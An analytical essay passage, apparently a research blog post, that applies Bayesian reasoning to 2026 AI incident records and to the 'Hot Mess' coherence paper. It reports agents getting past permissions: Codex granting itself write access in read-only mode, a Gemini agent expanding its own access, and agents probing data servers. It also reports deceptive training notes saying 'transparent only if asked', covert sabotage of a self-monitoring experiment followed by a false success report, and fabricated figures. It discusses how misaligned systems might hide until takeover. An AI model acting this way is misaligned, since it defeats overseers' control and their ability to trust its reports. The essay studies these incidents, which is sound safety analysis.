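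He put his prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior for deception was one in a thousand. The experiment rules out chance, so deception becomes nearly certain and the probability of telepathy rises to one in ten million. Another 37,100 trials with the same success rate wouldn't raise it further, because deception would explain them just as well.

For AI failures, the hypothesis that honest errors are commoner than we thought does the work of deception. Suppose investigators could observe an unlimited number of independent runs and so learn the total failure rate, f, exactly. A well-meaning system would have that rate if b equals f. A misaligned one would have it if b equals f − s. If our beliefs about b are the same under both hypotheses, the whole record has the ratio

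**P(b = f − s) / P(b = f)**

This is the most that counting can achieve. Suppose that s is 0.0002 and that, before seeing the record, we were 90% confident that b was 0.0020 and 10% confident that it was 0.0022. The record then shows a failure rate of 0.0022. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a prior of 1% rises to 8.3%, whether the record contains a million runs or a trillion. If the two values of b had seemed equally likely, the ratio would be 1 and we would have learned nothing about misalignment from the count.

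Getting past the ceiling requires making the rival explanation less likely. Jaynes faced this problem when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analyzing signals that improved on the standard one by orders of magnitude. Readers at first found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans, and more reports of their own success would not have helped. They gave away the computer programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, and people came to accept it. The equivalent for AI failures is to estimate b more precisely, and one good measurement can make thousands of old incidents more informative. For instance, researchers can give a model the fact it lacked and measure how often it still fails.

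Jaynes also warns that an audience's disbelief can be consistent and still wrong. When the mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle, France, in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. So although counting incidents can provide only limited evidence, that limit is not evidence that AI systems are well-meaning.

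### Patterns that more honest error would not explain

Some features of a set of failures, such as the direction of the errors, do not depend on how common honest errors are. A model that is unsure whether it may enter a system can wrongly conclude that it may, which lets it continue its task, or wrongly conclude that it may not, which delays it. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, a higher rate of them (b) produces more of both kinds without changing the proportions.

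Suppose that 90% of errors favor the task when a model is biased toward finishing it, and 50% do when the model is honest. An error that favors the task then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and any other error has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If all 12 of 12 errors favor the task, the combined ratio is 1.8¹², or about 1,157, which raises a 1% prior probability of bias to 92%. With 10 out of 12 the ratio is about 14, and with 8 out of 12 it is about 0.18, which is evidence against the bias. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a dozen errors that all favor the task can be stronger evidence than thousands of errors whose direction nobody recorded.

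AISI found that every invalid argument it saw Mythos 5 make favored the simulation. On this test, that result is weaker than the multiplication suggests, because the errors were not independent. Once a model has decided that a developer is fictional, it will misread later clues in the same way. At a correlation of 0.2, twelve errors count as 3.75 and the ratio falls from 1,157 to about 9. If a single early mistake produced all twelve, they count as one error and the ratio is 1.8.

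Selective noticing also shrinks the ratio for each error. People investigate when a model wrongly decides it has permission and attacks a stranger, but when a model stops because it wrongly decides it lacks permission, its owner just tries again. Suppose reviewers record every error that favors the task but only a quarter of the others. Then 80% of an honest model's recorded errors would favor the task, compared with about 97% of a biased model's. The ratio for each recorded error that favors the task would drop from 1.8 to about 1.22.

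Honest errors may also fall mostly in one direction for an innocent reason. For example, a prompt that says there is no internet access will make even a well-meaning model more likely to think that everything it reaches is simulated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some such influence makes honest errors favor the task 90% of the time too. The ratio for 12 out of 12 is then about 10. Jaynes's ceiling applies again, this time because the direction of honest errors is uncertain. The table shows the results for a prior of 1%.

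| Assumption about 12 errors that all favor the task | Joint ratio | Probability of the bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and fully recorded | 1,157 | 92% |
| Reviewers miss three-quarters of the errors the other way | 10.5 | 9.6% |
| 10% chance that honest errors lean the same way | 9.9 | 9.1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 9.1 | 8.4% |
| Correlation of 0.2 and missed errors | 2.1 | 2.1% |

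Investigators can reduce each of these weaknesses. They can draw transcripts at random, list the factual questions the model had to settle, and have reviewers mark the model's answers right or wrong without knowing which answer helped the task. They can also look for different kinds of errors that favor the task. For example, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, while Claude Opus 4.7 believed its target was real but wrongly concluded that it had permission. A misleading prompt about the internet explains the first error much better than the second, so the two together are stronger evidence of a shared bias than two errors of the first kind would be.

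A higher b also does not predict that agents will behave differently when someone is watching. Suppose agents break a rule in 4% of runs where nobody appears to be checking and in 1% of runs where they expect a check. If we had underestimated the rate of honest error, both figures should be higher than expected, but that alone would not make them differ. The difference could still be innocent, because mentioning a check may remind an agent of the rule. Testers can control for this by repeating the rule in both conditions and mentioning the check in only one.

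Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a similar case from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI. When a run grew too long, the model wrote a summary to continue from, and some instances used these summaries to tell later instances to conceal mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". A forgetful model would leave mistakes out of its report, but it would have no reason to plan what to disclose based on whether anyone asks. One such note among a huge number of summaries would be weak evidence, but later instances often followed the instructions, which is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards in training.

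A pattern that recurs across developers can rule out explanations that apply to only one of them. In each group of incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and made its own. They also report cases outside security testing that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found in public records. On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents doing ordinary data retrieval probed public data providers for weaknesses after normal methods had failed. One agent began probing minutes after a security service blocked its download from an Australian health agency, then fetched the same public file from the agency's pre-production server.

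No agent in these retrieval tasks was told to hack anything, so instructions can't excuse the behavior as they could in the security exercises. But the incidents are related. Transluce tied two of the three to the same swarm of OpenAI agents, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. Developers also train their models in similar ways, and every case involved a blocked task, which might confuse a well-meaning agent too. The repeated incidents are evidence that current training makes agents too willing to work around obstacles, but much weaker evidence that several developers' models independently acquired goals of their own.

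### Varied evidence and its exceptions

The intuitive idea that two different tests confirm a hypothesis more than the same test run twice, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is usually but not always true. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modeled an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or completely useless, and we don't know which. A useless instrument gives a positive result with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. They proved that a second positive result from the same instrument always adds some support. They then compared this with a positive result from a second, independent instrument.

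Suppose the instrument is an AI monitor that reports that a model is biased toward its task, and let u be the probability that the monitor is useless. The table gives the ratio in favor of the bias for two illustrative monitors. The last row instead assumes that a useless monitor gives the same answer every time.

| Reports of bias | u = 0.5, a = 0.5 | u = 0.9, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 | 1.6 |
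| Two reports from different monitors | 9 | 2.4 |
| Two reports from the same monitor | 5 | 3.8 |
| Two reports from the same monitor, if useless monitors always repeat themselves | 3 | 1.6 |

In the first column, alarms from two different monitors are stronger evidence than two alarms from the same monitor, as intuition suggests. In the second column, the reverse is true. A useless monitor there would rarely raise one alarm and very rarely raise two, so a second alarm from the same monitor is a sign that it works, whereas an alarm from a different monitor gives no such support to the first. In this model, the exception occurs whenever u × (1 − a) is greater than one half, which means that the monitor is probably useless and that useless monitors seldom raise alarms. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) had already reported this exception in a preprint.

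The exception depends on unreliable instruments giving random results. Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) treats them as systematically biased instead, and the thesis then holds when we compare complete independence with complete dependence. As the last row of the table shows, a monitor that always outputs "biased" will do so again, so repeating the test adds nothing. But Claveau also found that between these extremes, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) argues that both models are too extreme because they assume that an unreliable instrument carries no information. It models instruments that are reliable but make random errors, or that are biased but not always in the same way.

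AI classifiers probably resemble the biased instrument more than the random one. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues had nine language models score the same 52 posts three times each, each model's scores agreed closely across the three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with an agreement of 0.98 out of 1. If it scores a post wrongly, running it again will almost certainly repeat the error. Averaging in a second model's scores did not help either. The best pair, Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, matched the human reviewers slightly less well than Opus 4.6 alone. A different source adds little if it is less accurate or makes the same mistakes.

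*Failures of the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, which explores these exceptions further, suggests that the thesis can still guide action. That seems right for AI incidents. The exceptions arise when an instrument of doubtful reliability becomes more credible by repeating a rare result, so they are no reason to prefer a tenth failure from the same faulty test environment to a first failure from a new one.

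### 698 incidents from social media

*Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, is the largest attempt to collect incidents. They gathered 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, reduced these to 183,420. Opus 4.6, instructed instead to assume mundane error when in doubt, then scored the remaining posts, and 895 reached the threshold of 5.

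Many of the 895 posts described the same events, and 112 of them were about one user's agent deleting her email. The researchers merged posts with similar wording, then posts that named the same product and the same kind of act within 60 days, and checked the larger groups by hand. This left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. About three-quarters of the incidents therefore only just met the threshold of 5, and a slightly stricter scorer could have removed most of the total.

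Removing duplicates is difficult even by hand. The software had merged five posts about Replit into one group. Two evidently described the deletion of Lemkin's database in July 2025, two described the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' failures. The reviewers split the group into five incidents, although they described one post as a later report and another as a follow-up. This has little effect on a total of 698, but anyone who multiplied together a ratio for each incident on the list would count the same deletion twice and date it to a period in which it did not happen.

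The collection is useless for adding up weak evidence from many incidents, because the rule of defaulting to mundane error discards such evidence. The published breakdown covers only scores of 5 and above, so it leaves out the 182,525 posts where any weak evidence would be.

We also can't multiply 698 larger ratios together. The 895 posts are about 0.5% of those Opus 4.6 scored. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one innocent post in 200, scoring errors alone would produce about 900 such posts. The check against human reviewers used 52 posts, far too few to rule out that error rate. Even 52 innocent posts with no false alarms would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%. These figures illustrate the ceiling and don't estimate how many incidents are false. A reader would have to examine a random sample of the incidents closely to learn whether the real number is nearer 700 or 70.

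Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't explain the whole rise. But several companies released new agents during those months, and five times as many agent runs at an unchanged failure rate would produce about the same rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how inclined models are to scheme without knowing how often a model could have schemed and did not. They add that the most severe cases are hard to verify as scheming, because poor understanding of instructions might explain them better.

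Some of the cases look less like confusion. One agent was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode and then gave itself permission to write a file. An agent built on Google's Gemini edited a configuration file to expand its own access. Another agent, whose owner had revoked its access to a chat service, posted through a second agent's account. The four cases involve more than one developer, and all four errors, if they are errors, favor getting the task done.

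But the direction test can't use them, because the researchers searched for words associated with scheming and told the scoring model to exclude or heavily penalize refusals. An agent that wrongly decided it lacked permission and gave up would hardly ever enter the collection, even if such agents were just as common.

### Eighteen incidents with primary sources

Lemieux and Abouzeid studied only 18 incidents, but in depth. The incidents date from February to September 2026, and each had a published first-hand account from a developer, government, independent investigator or victim. Incidents known only from the press were left out. Each researcher coded all 18 independently, and then they settled their disagreements. They rated separately how confident we can be that an AI agent performed the act and how confident we can be about why. They gave a high rating on the second question only to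 cases with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

Their table sorts the incidents into 16 groups. Confidence that an agent acted is high for 13 groups and between medium and high for one more. Confidence about the cause is high for only one group, an economics experiment in which pricing agents colluded. It is medium for seven groups and low for eight.

Confidence that the failure happened and that a machine was responsible does not by itself raise the likelihood ratio, because we take both facts as given when we use Bayes' rule to compare the two hypotheses. In one case, an OpenAI model whose task was to find county earnings data tried disposable email addresses, searched for leaked access keys and logged in with one. It still failed to get the data, then supplied nine figures that it claimed to have read from a chart. Nobody seriously doubts that the model did this, but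 Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in the reason as low.

The Hugging Face attack shows that further investigation does not always settle the cause. METR emphasized the agents' curiosity about the scorer, but Hugging Face concluded that the agents were apparently looking for stored answers to cheat. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the correct answer but mistakenly believed the scorer would also check for the intended method.

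The 18 incidents are also far from independent. Lemieux and Abouzeid sort them into three organizational groups and four behavioral ones, and warn that incidents within an organizational group are "not independent replications". If each had an illustrative ratio of 1.1, 18 independent incidents would give a joint ratio of 5.6, while seven groups counted once each would give 1.9. Even the seven groups overlap, because the message board that OpenAI's agents made out of a software repository and the attack that agents organized on it are separate entries. Seven of the 16 rows in the table concern OpenAI alone.

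The two collections disagree sharply about one case. An agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this incident their only score of 8. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in both the attribution and the cause as low, because an anonymous person was operating the agent. The owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behavior. This is some evidence that the owner didn't prompt the attack, but an owner who had would also have had reason to release harmless instructions. A human author therefore remains a possible explanation, alongside misalignment and honest error, so the most striking incident in a collection can still be one of the least certain.

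Neither collection includes cases in which an agent met the same obstacle and behaved well. Lemieux and Abouzeid say their collection therefore can't show how common misbehavior is, or whether the conditions they identify cause it. They find that technical explanations, such as faulty test environments and badly designed rewards, fit much of the record as well as their own theories do.

Better records would help with some of this. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common format that countries and companies could share. Each record would state the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, and how people detected it. It would also separate observed behavior from hypotheses about intent. Using such records in Bayes' rule would also require the number of runs in which the same thing could have happened. Of the 2026 incident reports that Lemieux and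 Abouzeid examined, only AISI's gave that number.

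## Reasoning from weaker systems to stronger ones

Even a complete record of the AI failures of 2026 would mainly be evidence about the systems of 2026. Many people who follow the incidents worry more about much stronger systems, which might be impossible to correct. Whether today's system is misaligned and whether its much stronger successor will be misaligned are separate questions, and evidence about the first bears on the second only as far as the two are linked.

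### The cap on what today's failures can show

Let T be the claim that today's system is misaligned and S the claim that the successor will be. Then

**P(S) = P(S|T) × P(T) + P(S|not T) × P(not T)**

Suppose today's system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and its successor has a 50% chance of being misaligned if today's system is and a 30% chance if it is not. The forecast for the successor is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 34%. Proof that today's system is misaligned would raise the forecast to 50%, and proof that it is not would lower it to 30%. Nothing investigators learn about whether today's system is misaligned can move the forecast outside that range.

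Even the proof has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9 as evidence about the successor, because it moves the odds from 34:66 to 50:50. Weaker evidence moves the forecast less. In the earlier illustration of the PyPI incident, one failure raised the probability of misalignment from 20% to 60%, which would move this forecast from 34% to 42%. The change in the forecast equals the change in P(T) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which is 0.2 here and measures the strength of the link. The table compares three illustrative links.

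| Link | P(S) if today's system is misaligned | P(S) if it is not | Forecast when P(T) is 20% | Forecast when T is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.1 | 24% | 80% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 34% | 50% |
| Weak | 0.35 | 0.3 | 31% | 35% |

Two people could therefore agree that Mythos 5 was misaligned and still make very different forecasts.

The main argument for a strong link between weaker and stronger systems is that developers train each model much as they trained the last, so a fault caused by the training method will probably return. Similar failures at several developers suggest that some faults come from shared methods. Faults can also return in another form after a repair. Mythos 5.1, for example, almost never attacked outsiders in AISI's scenarios but still reached outside its sandbox in a newer test. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Where I agree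 and disagree with Eliezer* that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low to high intelligence. He expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases.

Smaller steps between generations make each link stronger but require more links. If each generation depends only on the one before, the strengths of the links multiply, so even a very strong link of 0.9 between neighboring generations leaves a link of only about 0.35 after ten generations.

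Misalignment in today's system is also weaker evidence of misalignment in its successor if developers fix the faults they find. A known fault is easier to train away than an unknown one, so discovering misalignment today could lower the risk from the successor. But developers can only train away faults they notice, so if a successor is still misaligned after many rounds of repair, its misalignment is more likely to be a kind that causes few visible failures. Today's visible failures are a poor guide to that kind of misalignment.

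Differences in ability weaken the link further. Some faults depend on a system's limits and may disappear as it improves, but good behavior may depend on those limits too. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by an alignment researcher, claims that no existing AI is aligned and that current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. Someone who believes this already puts P(T) close to 1, so another incident can hardly change their forecast.

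The cap applies only to evidence about *whether* today's system is misaligned, because evidence about *why* it is misaligned can change the conditional probabilities. If developers try three times to train a fault away and it returns each time, P(S|T) might reasonably rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the forecast could pass 50%. If one added training exercise removes the fault in every later model, P(S|T) should fall. The cause of a failure can therefore matter more for predicting stronger systems than certainty that the failing system was misaligned.

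### The dilemma of weak and strong systems

There is a pessimistic argument that convincing failures will never arrive in time:

1. Weaker systems often fail innocently, so their failures are weak evidence of misalignment.
2. Stronger systems seldom fail innocently, but a strong misaligned system would foresee which acts people notice and would avoid or hide them.
3. A failure is strong evidence only if misalignment causes visible failures much more often than honest error does.
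4. So strong evidence may never appear, or may appear only when nobody can correct the system any longer.

The premise about weaker systems is true of most failures, but not all. A confused agent may well delete the wrong database, but it is unlikely to write a note telling later instances to be "transparent only if asked", as GPT-5.6 Sol did in training. For an act like that, b may be low even in a fairly weak system.

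The premise about stronger systems assumes that the system is intelligent, has a reason to hide its misalignment, and can hide it across an enormous number of runs. A system with task-bound misalignment may have no reason to hide once its task is done. Hiding successfully also gets harder as honest errors become rarer. If b is one in 10,000, a system that also slips visibly once in 10,000 runs has a likelihood ratio of 2. To keep the ratio at 1.1, it can slip visibly only once in 100,000 runs.

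Christiano doubts that AI systems could hide their abilities until a good moment to act, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that training selects against systems that hold back. This is a good argument against hidden abilities but a weaker one against hidden intentions. A system can do impressive work every day and still wait to break rules until it can do so safely.

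Three illustrative stages show what the argument depends on. Since s counts only visible failures, it falls when a system learns to hide failures. The ratio is still 1 + s/b. The last column gives the average number of runs needed for a misaligned system's whole record, including runs without failure, to reach a ratio of 100.

| Stage | b | s | Ratio for one failure | Runs needed for a ratio of 100 |
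|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: many honest errors, little hiding | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.05 | about 185,000 |
| Middle: few honest errors, little hiding | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3 | about 3,500 |
| Strong: very few honest errors, skilled hiding | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1.1 | about 9.5 million |

A single failure provides almost no evidence in the weak and strong stages. In the middle stage, it would raise a 10% prior to 25%. The argument therefore succeeds if systems become reliable and good at hiding at about the same time, but fails if they become reliable much earlier.

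A large developer may well collect 185,000 runs in the weak stage too, but it would still need the middle stage, because the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that b is known exactly. In the weak stage, s is only 5% of b, so an estimate of honest error that is 5% too low would produce the same excess of failures. In the middle stage, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three. Few people could defend an estimate of b to within 5%, but they may be able to defend one to within a factor of three.

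If the middle stage exists, it also has to last long enough for developers to understand the failures and fix the models. A busy company could collect the failures from 3,500 runs very quickly, but understanding them takes longer. Anthropic took about seven weeks from the start of its review to withdraw its first explanation of the Claude incidents, and it still had to train, test and release better models after that. A two-year middle stage would leave time for many such rounds, but a two-month stage would barely leave time for one. People who expect a short stage therefore have reason to act before they have proof.

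### Whether the middle stage exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the development of AI into two periods. The book's *A Closer Look at Before and After* defines Before as the time when an AI is not yet capable enough to kill us or to resist being aligned, and After as the time when it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align the AI Before, that the alignment has to carry over to After, and that developers can never thoroughly test their methods in the conditions that matter, however empirical their work on weaker systems feels.

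This argument holds even if ability grows smoothly, because a system's options may change abruptly once it can defeat any attempt to correct it. Before then, it might behave well only because people would catch it if it misbehaved, and every test would measure its behavior under that threat.

A misaligned system may still reveal itself early. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one reader concedes that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to come later, but adds that an AI with a chance above 95% would be in a significantly new environment. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its present values before it could succeed might make a clumsy or partial attempt.

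Suppose an attempt by a misaligned system would succeed with probability 0.1 now and 0.9 next year, and a failed attempt ends its chances. Waiting is rational only if the system's probability of surviving unchanged until next year is above 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Many models might not meet that condition. But a system that expects its successors to share its aims can still wait, because they could pursue those aims after it is replaced. So frequent replacement makes early attempts more likely mainly when misaligned systems' aims differ from one generation to the next.

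Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. He also thinks that before any AI can decisively overpower humans, other systems will have done slightly less impressive things.

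The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where every rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The *non-review* objects that our experience with AI so far does not suggest this picture is right. It also criticizes the book for describing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back.

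The complaint about selective examples is fair. But in the exploding ladder analogy, every rung below the top is safe, so the absence of a disaster with weaker AI systems is poor evidence against the analogy. Failures that grew gradually more serious would be better evidence against it, because the ladder analogy implies no warning before the top rung.

Christiano is less optimistic than his reply to Yudkowsky may suggest. He thinks developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He expects little time between weak and very strong systems, and thinks there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He expects the table's middle stage to be informative, but it may be short and would be easy to waste. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its lessons would carry over to After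 even if people used it well.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplies five probabilities to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will cause extinction or lasting loss of control. One of them assumes a 60% chance that, if attempts at alignment have failed, people will see near-misses and shut the dangerous systems down. Without the chance of a shutdown, his estimate would be about 6.5%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that people who reason in stages like this do not update enough after each one. If all known methods of alignment have failed, for example, it is more likely that developers were careless or that the systems hid their faults, and either would make the chance of a timely shutdown lower than 60%.

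The incidents of 2026 support each side on different points. Mythos 5 looks like a middle-stage system, at least for task-bound misalignment, because lack of ability doesn't explain its behavior well and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Investigators could study the fault, and later models showed it much less often, which is the kind of trial and error Christiano describes.

A simulation suggests that AI models may also conceal their actions clumsily before they can do it well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI lab whose next experiment would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to the experiment. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues and that it had to "intervene subtly", so it replaced the key data with zeros to make the run do nothing,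 and then reported success. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data, it admitted what it had done.

Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Confusion or eagerness to finish the task doesn't explain this well, because the model was working against its task. However, the scenario gave it a history of objecting, and in 12 of the 20 runs it said it suspected it was being tested, so some of its behavior may have been role-play. The simulation also doesn't show that it would pursue the same aim in unrelated work.

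Other facts from 2026 favor the pessimists. Some of the attacks went unnoticed for months, and all the real incidents involved systems that people could still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that correctable systems would have no visible failures, and gradualists expected failures too. The incidents are therefore about equally likely under a sharp break and a gradual change (a likelihood ratio near 1), even though they are good evidence about Mythos 5.

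### The "Hot Mess" paper

Another possibility is that stronger systems will be too inconsistent to hide anything reliably. *The Hot Mess of AI*, from Anthropic's fellowship program, tests whether models fail in a consistent direction or at random. The researchers put the same question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average:

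**error = bias² + variance**

**error-incoherence = variance / error**

The researchers calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors are all scatter scores 1. The score reflects the kind of errors rather than their number, so a model that makes fewer errors can have a higher score.

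The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

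The clearest result was that random error made up a larger share of models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had a higher share of random error, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, the random share of their errors fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. In the optimizer experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably. The paper also reports a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The entities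 that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced the randomness slightly in most cases. Averaging many answers helped more, with variance inversely proportional to the number averaged. But an agent usually can't repeat and average actions such as sending an email or deleting a database.

*The Hot Mess of AI* infers that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The version on Anthropic's blog gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper concludes that safety researchers should focus relatively more on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. If developers train a model toward the wrong target, greater ability could remove its other errors and leave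 mostly consistent errors.

If the inference is right, it weakens the pessimistic premise about stronger systems, since an erratic system could not hide its misalignment for long. But it would not create a middle stage, because random accidents on long tasks would also keep b high, and each failure would remain weak evidence, as in the weak stage.

#### What the critics dispute

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM, argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent, while a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would score as highly incoherent even if it almost never failed. RobertM also disputes the trend with size, noting that the incoherence score of Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions.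 He adds that the small models in the optimizer experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, which is almost no evidence of what a capable system would be inclined to do.

One of the researchers agreed, in a reply to RobertM's post, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologized for parts of the blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper. He expects measured trends in types of error to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He points out that training reduces total error without targeting bias or variance in particular, so developers' efforts to make models reliable don't determine which will dominate. He also denies that the paper ignores scheming, arguing that a schemer would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome and so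 count as biased.

That is true of a schemer that acts against its developers every time. But if a careful schemer did so in only one of a thousand runs, its usual answer would be correct. The measure would then count nearly all its error as variance, and could classify the most worrying kind of misaligned system as a hot mess.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that the problem applies generally to the original paper's main multiple-choice results. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Graham and colleagues invented simple cases and scored them with the original code. A model that chose the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that chose the same wrong answer eight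 times out of nine scored 0.125.

As a result, the score can rise just because a model gets better. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly eight times out of nine and gives the same wrong answer to another all nine times. Only one of its ten errors differs from its usual answer, so it scores about 0.1. A larger model behaves the same way on the first question but always gets the second right. Its only error differs from its usual answer, so it scores about 1, even though its answers are no more scattered than the small model's.

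Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. This is a serious objection to the claim that larger models become more incoherent, but it does not directly refute the finding about longer reasoning.

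That finding has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter could then come from the questions rather than the models. The comparison between long and short attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it mixes several causes. An agent may lose track of an important fact during a long task, fail to look for a fact it needs, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. The essay proposes repeating the important fact just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that persist despite both changes would point to faulty values. The author expects few to persist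 but has not run the test. In Anthropic's similar experiments on the incidents, Mythos 5 often continued even after new evidence had changed what it said about its target.

Some of the disagreement is about policy. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that organizations should concentrate on preventing accidents. She argues that the measurement method needs questions with known answers, so it can't detect a system that stays consistent while its outputs slowly drift away from reality. Kinne founded a company that has a method for detecting such drift, so she has a stake in this objection, but the paper she criticizes concedes that its method needs well-defined targets.

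The paper therefore provides fairly good evidence that errors vary more when models reason for longer, but poor evidence that stronger systems will be too erratic to pursue hidden aims. Wrong exam answers also differ from forbidden acts that a system has reason to conceal, so a model that is erratic on chemistry questions could still be consistent about avoiding detection.

Graham and colleagues also raise a problem with estimating s from models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. They asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted the incompatible positions in the answers to each question. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Such a model would probably reveal its misalignment much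 more often than a strong system with one steady aim, so an estimate of s based on it would be too high for the strong system. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in two other altered models, which suggests that better stand-ins are possible.

### Why falling failure rates are hard to read

A lower failure rate in newer models may not mean that they are better aligned. In the three illustrative stages, a misaligned system's total visible failure rate, b + s, falls from 2.1% in the weak stage to 0.3% in the middle stage and 0.011% in the strong stage. Its failures become about 190 times rarer although it is misaligned throughout. A well-meaning system's failures would become 200 times rarer over the same stages, so the two declines look almost identical.

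Part of an improvement can also come from how researchers choose their tests. Lynch and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times each in the scenario in which Gemini committed sabotage. Claude Opus 4.5 intervened without authorization in 8 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5, including interventions the model disclosed. The two later models look better than the two earlier ones, but 20 runs are too few to rank them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30% for Opus 4.7 and from about 11% to 47% for Opus 4.8.

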